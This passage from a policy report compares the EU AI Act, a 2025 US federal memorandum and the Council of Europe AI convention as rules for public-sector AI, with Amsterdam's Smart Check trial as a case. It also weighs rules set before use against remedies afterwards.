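There is less evidence on whether anyone uses these documents. Smart Check had a detailed register entry, but Amsterdam dropped the system because of its trial results. An entry would give outsiders something to check if it included error rates by group rather than only a general description of the system's purpose.

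### Rules in the United States and the Council of Europe

US federal agencies follow an April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal.

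The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The EU and the United States signed it. The convention requires countries to protect democratic processes, including people's ability to form opinions freely, from AI that could undermine them. After signing, a country must also ratify the treaty to be bound by it.

| | EU AI Act | US memorandum | Council of Europe convention |
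|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Public and private providers and deployers | Federal agencies | Countries that ratify it |
| Assessment before use | Public bodies, for high-risk systems | Agencies, for high-impact systems | Countries must provide for assessing risks |
| Help for people affected | Explanation and complaint to a regulator | Human review and appeal, where appropriate | Effective remedies under national law |
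| If someone breaks the rules | Fines or withdrawal of the system | The agency must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver | Pressure from other countries, but no fines |

A US memorandum to federal agencies requires them to stop using AI systems that don't meet its requirements, but an official in the same agency can waive those requirements. People who lose a benefit generally cannot sue to enforce the memorandum, although they may have rights under other laws. The memorandum also does not directly bind the states, which decide who gets food stamps.

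The convention covers more countries but leaves them more freedom. They must apply it to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, but they can choose different measures for other companies. The convention might therefore have little effect on a chatbot or social media platform in a country that chose weak measures.

### Rules before use or remedies afterwards

Critics of the AI Act prefer lighter initial rules, with liability and appeals for any harm that follows. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act over-regulates high-risk systems and that the postponement merely bought time. Rules set in advance also require people to predict harms that may appear only in use, as some of Smart Check's biases did. If the duties are expensive, a city may keep caseworkers whose biases nobody measures, and small organisations may abandon voting advice tools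 that would have been better than a general chatbot.

Supporters of binding rules can point to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where remedies came too late for many families. Liability deters an agency only if victims discover what happened, can prove it and are able to wait for a remedy. A court cannot give people back a vote they missed in an election. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement of the Act.

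Advance rules are more justified where people cannot see or undo an error, as with a hidden risk score or a wrong polling date. Later correction may be enough for a tool that summarises comments, provided that residents can look up how it classified theirs. The AI Act requires the wrong kind of evidence, a written assessment rather than a trial. Amsterdam's live trial cost far less than compensating wrongly accused parents would have. A law could require such a trial before a city uses a score on everybody, and could make the city publish the error rates for each group and show that its officials catch enough of the mistakes.
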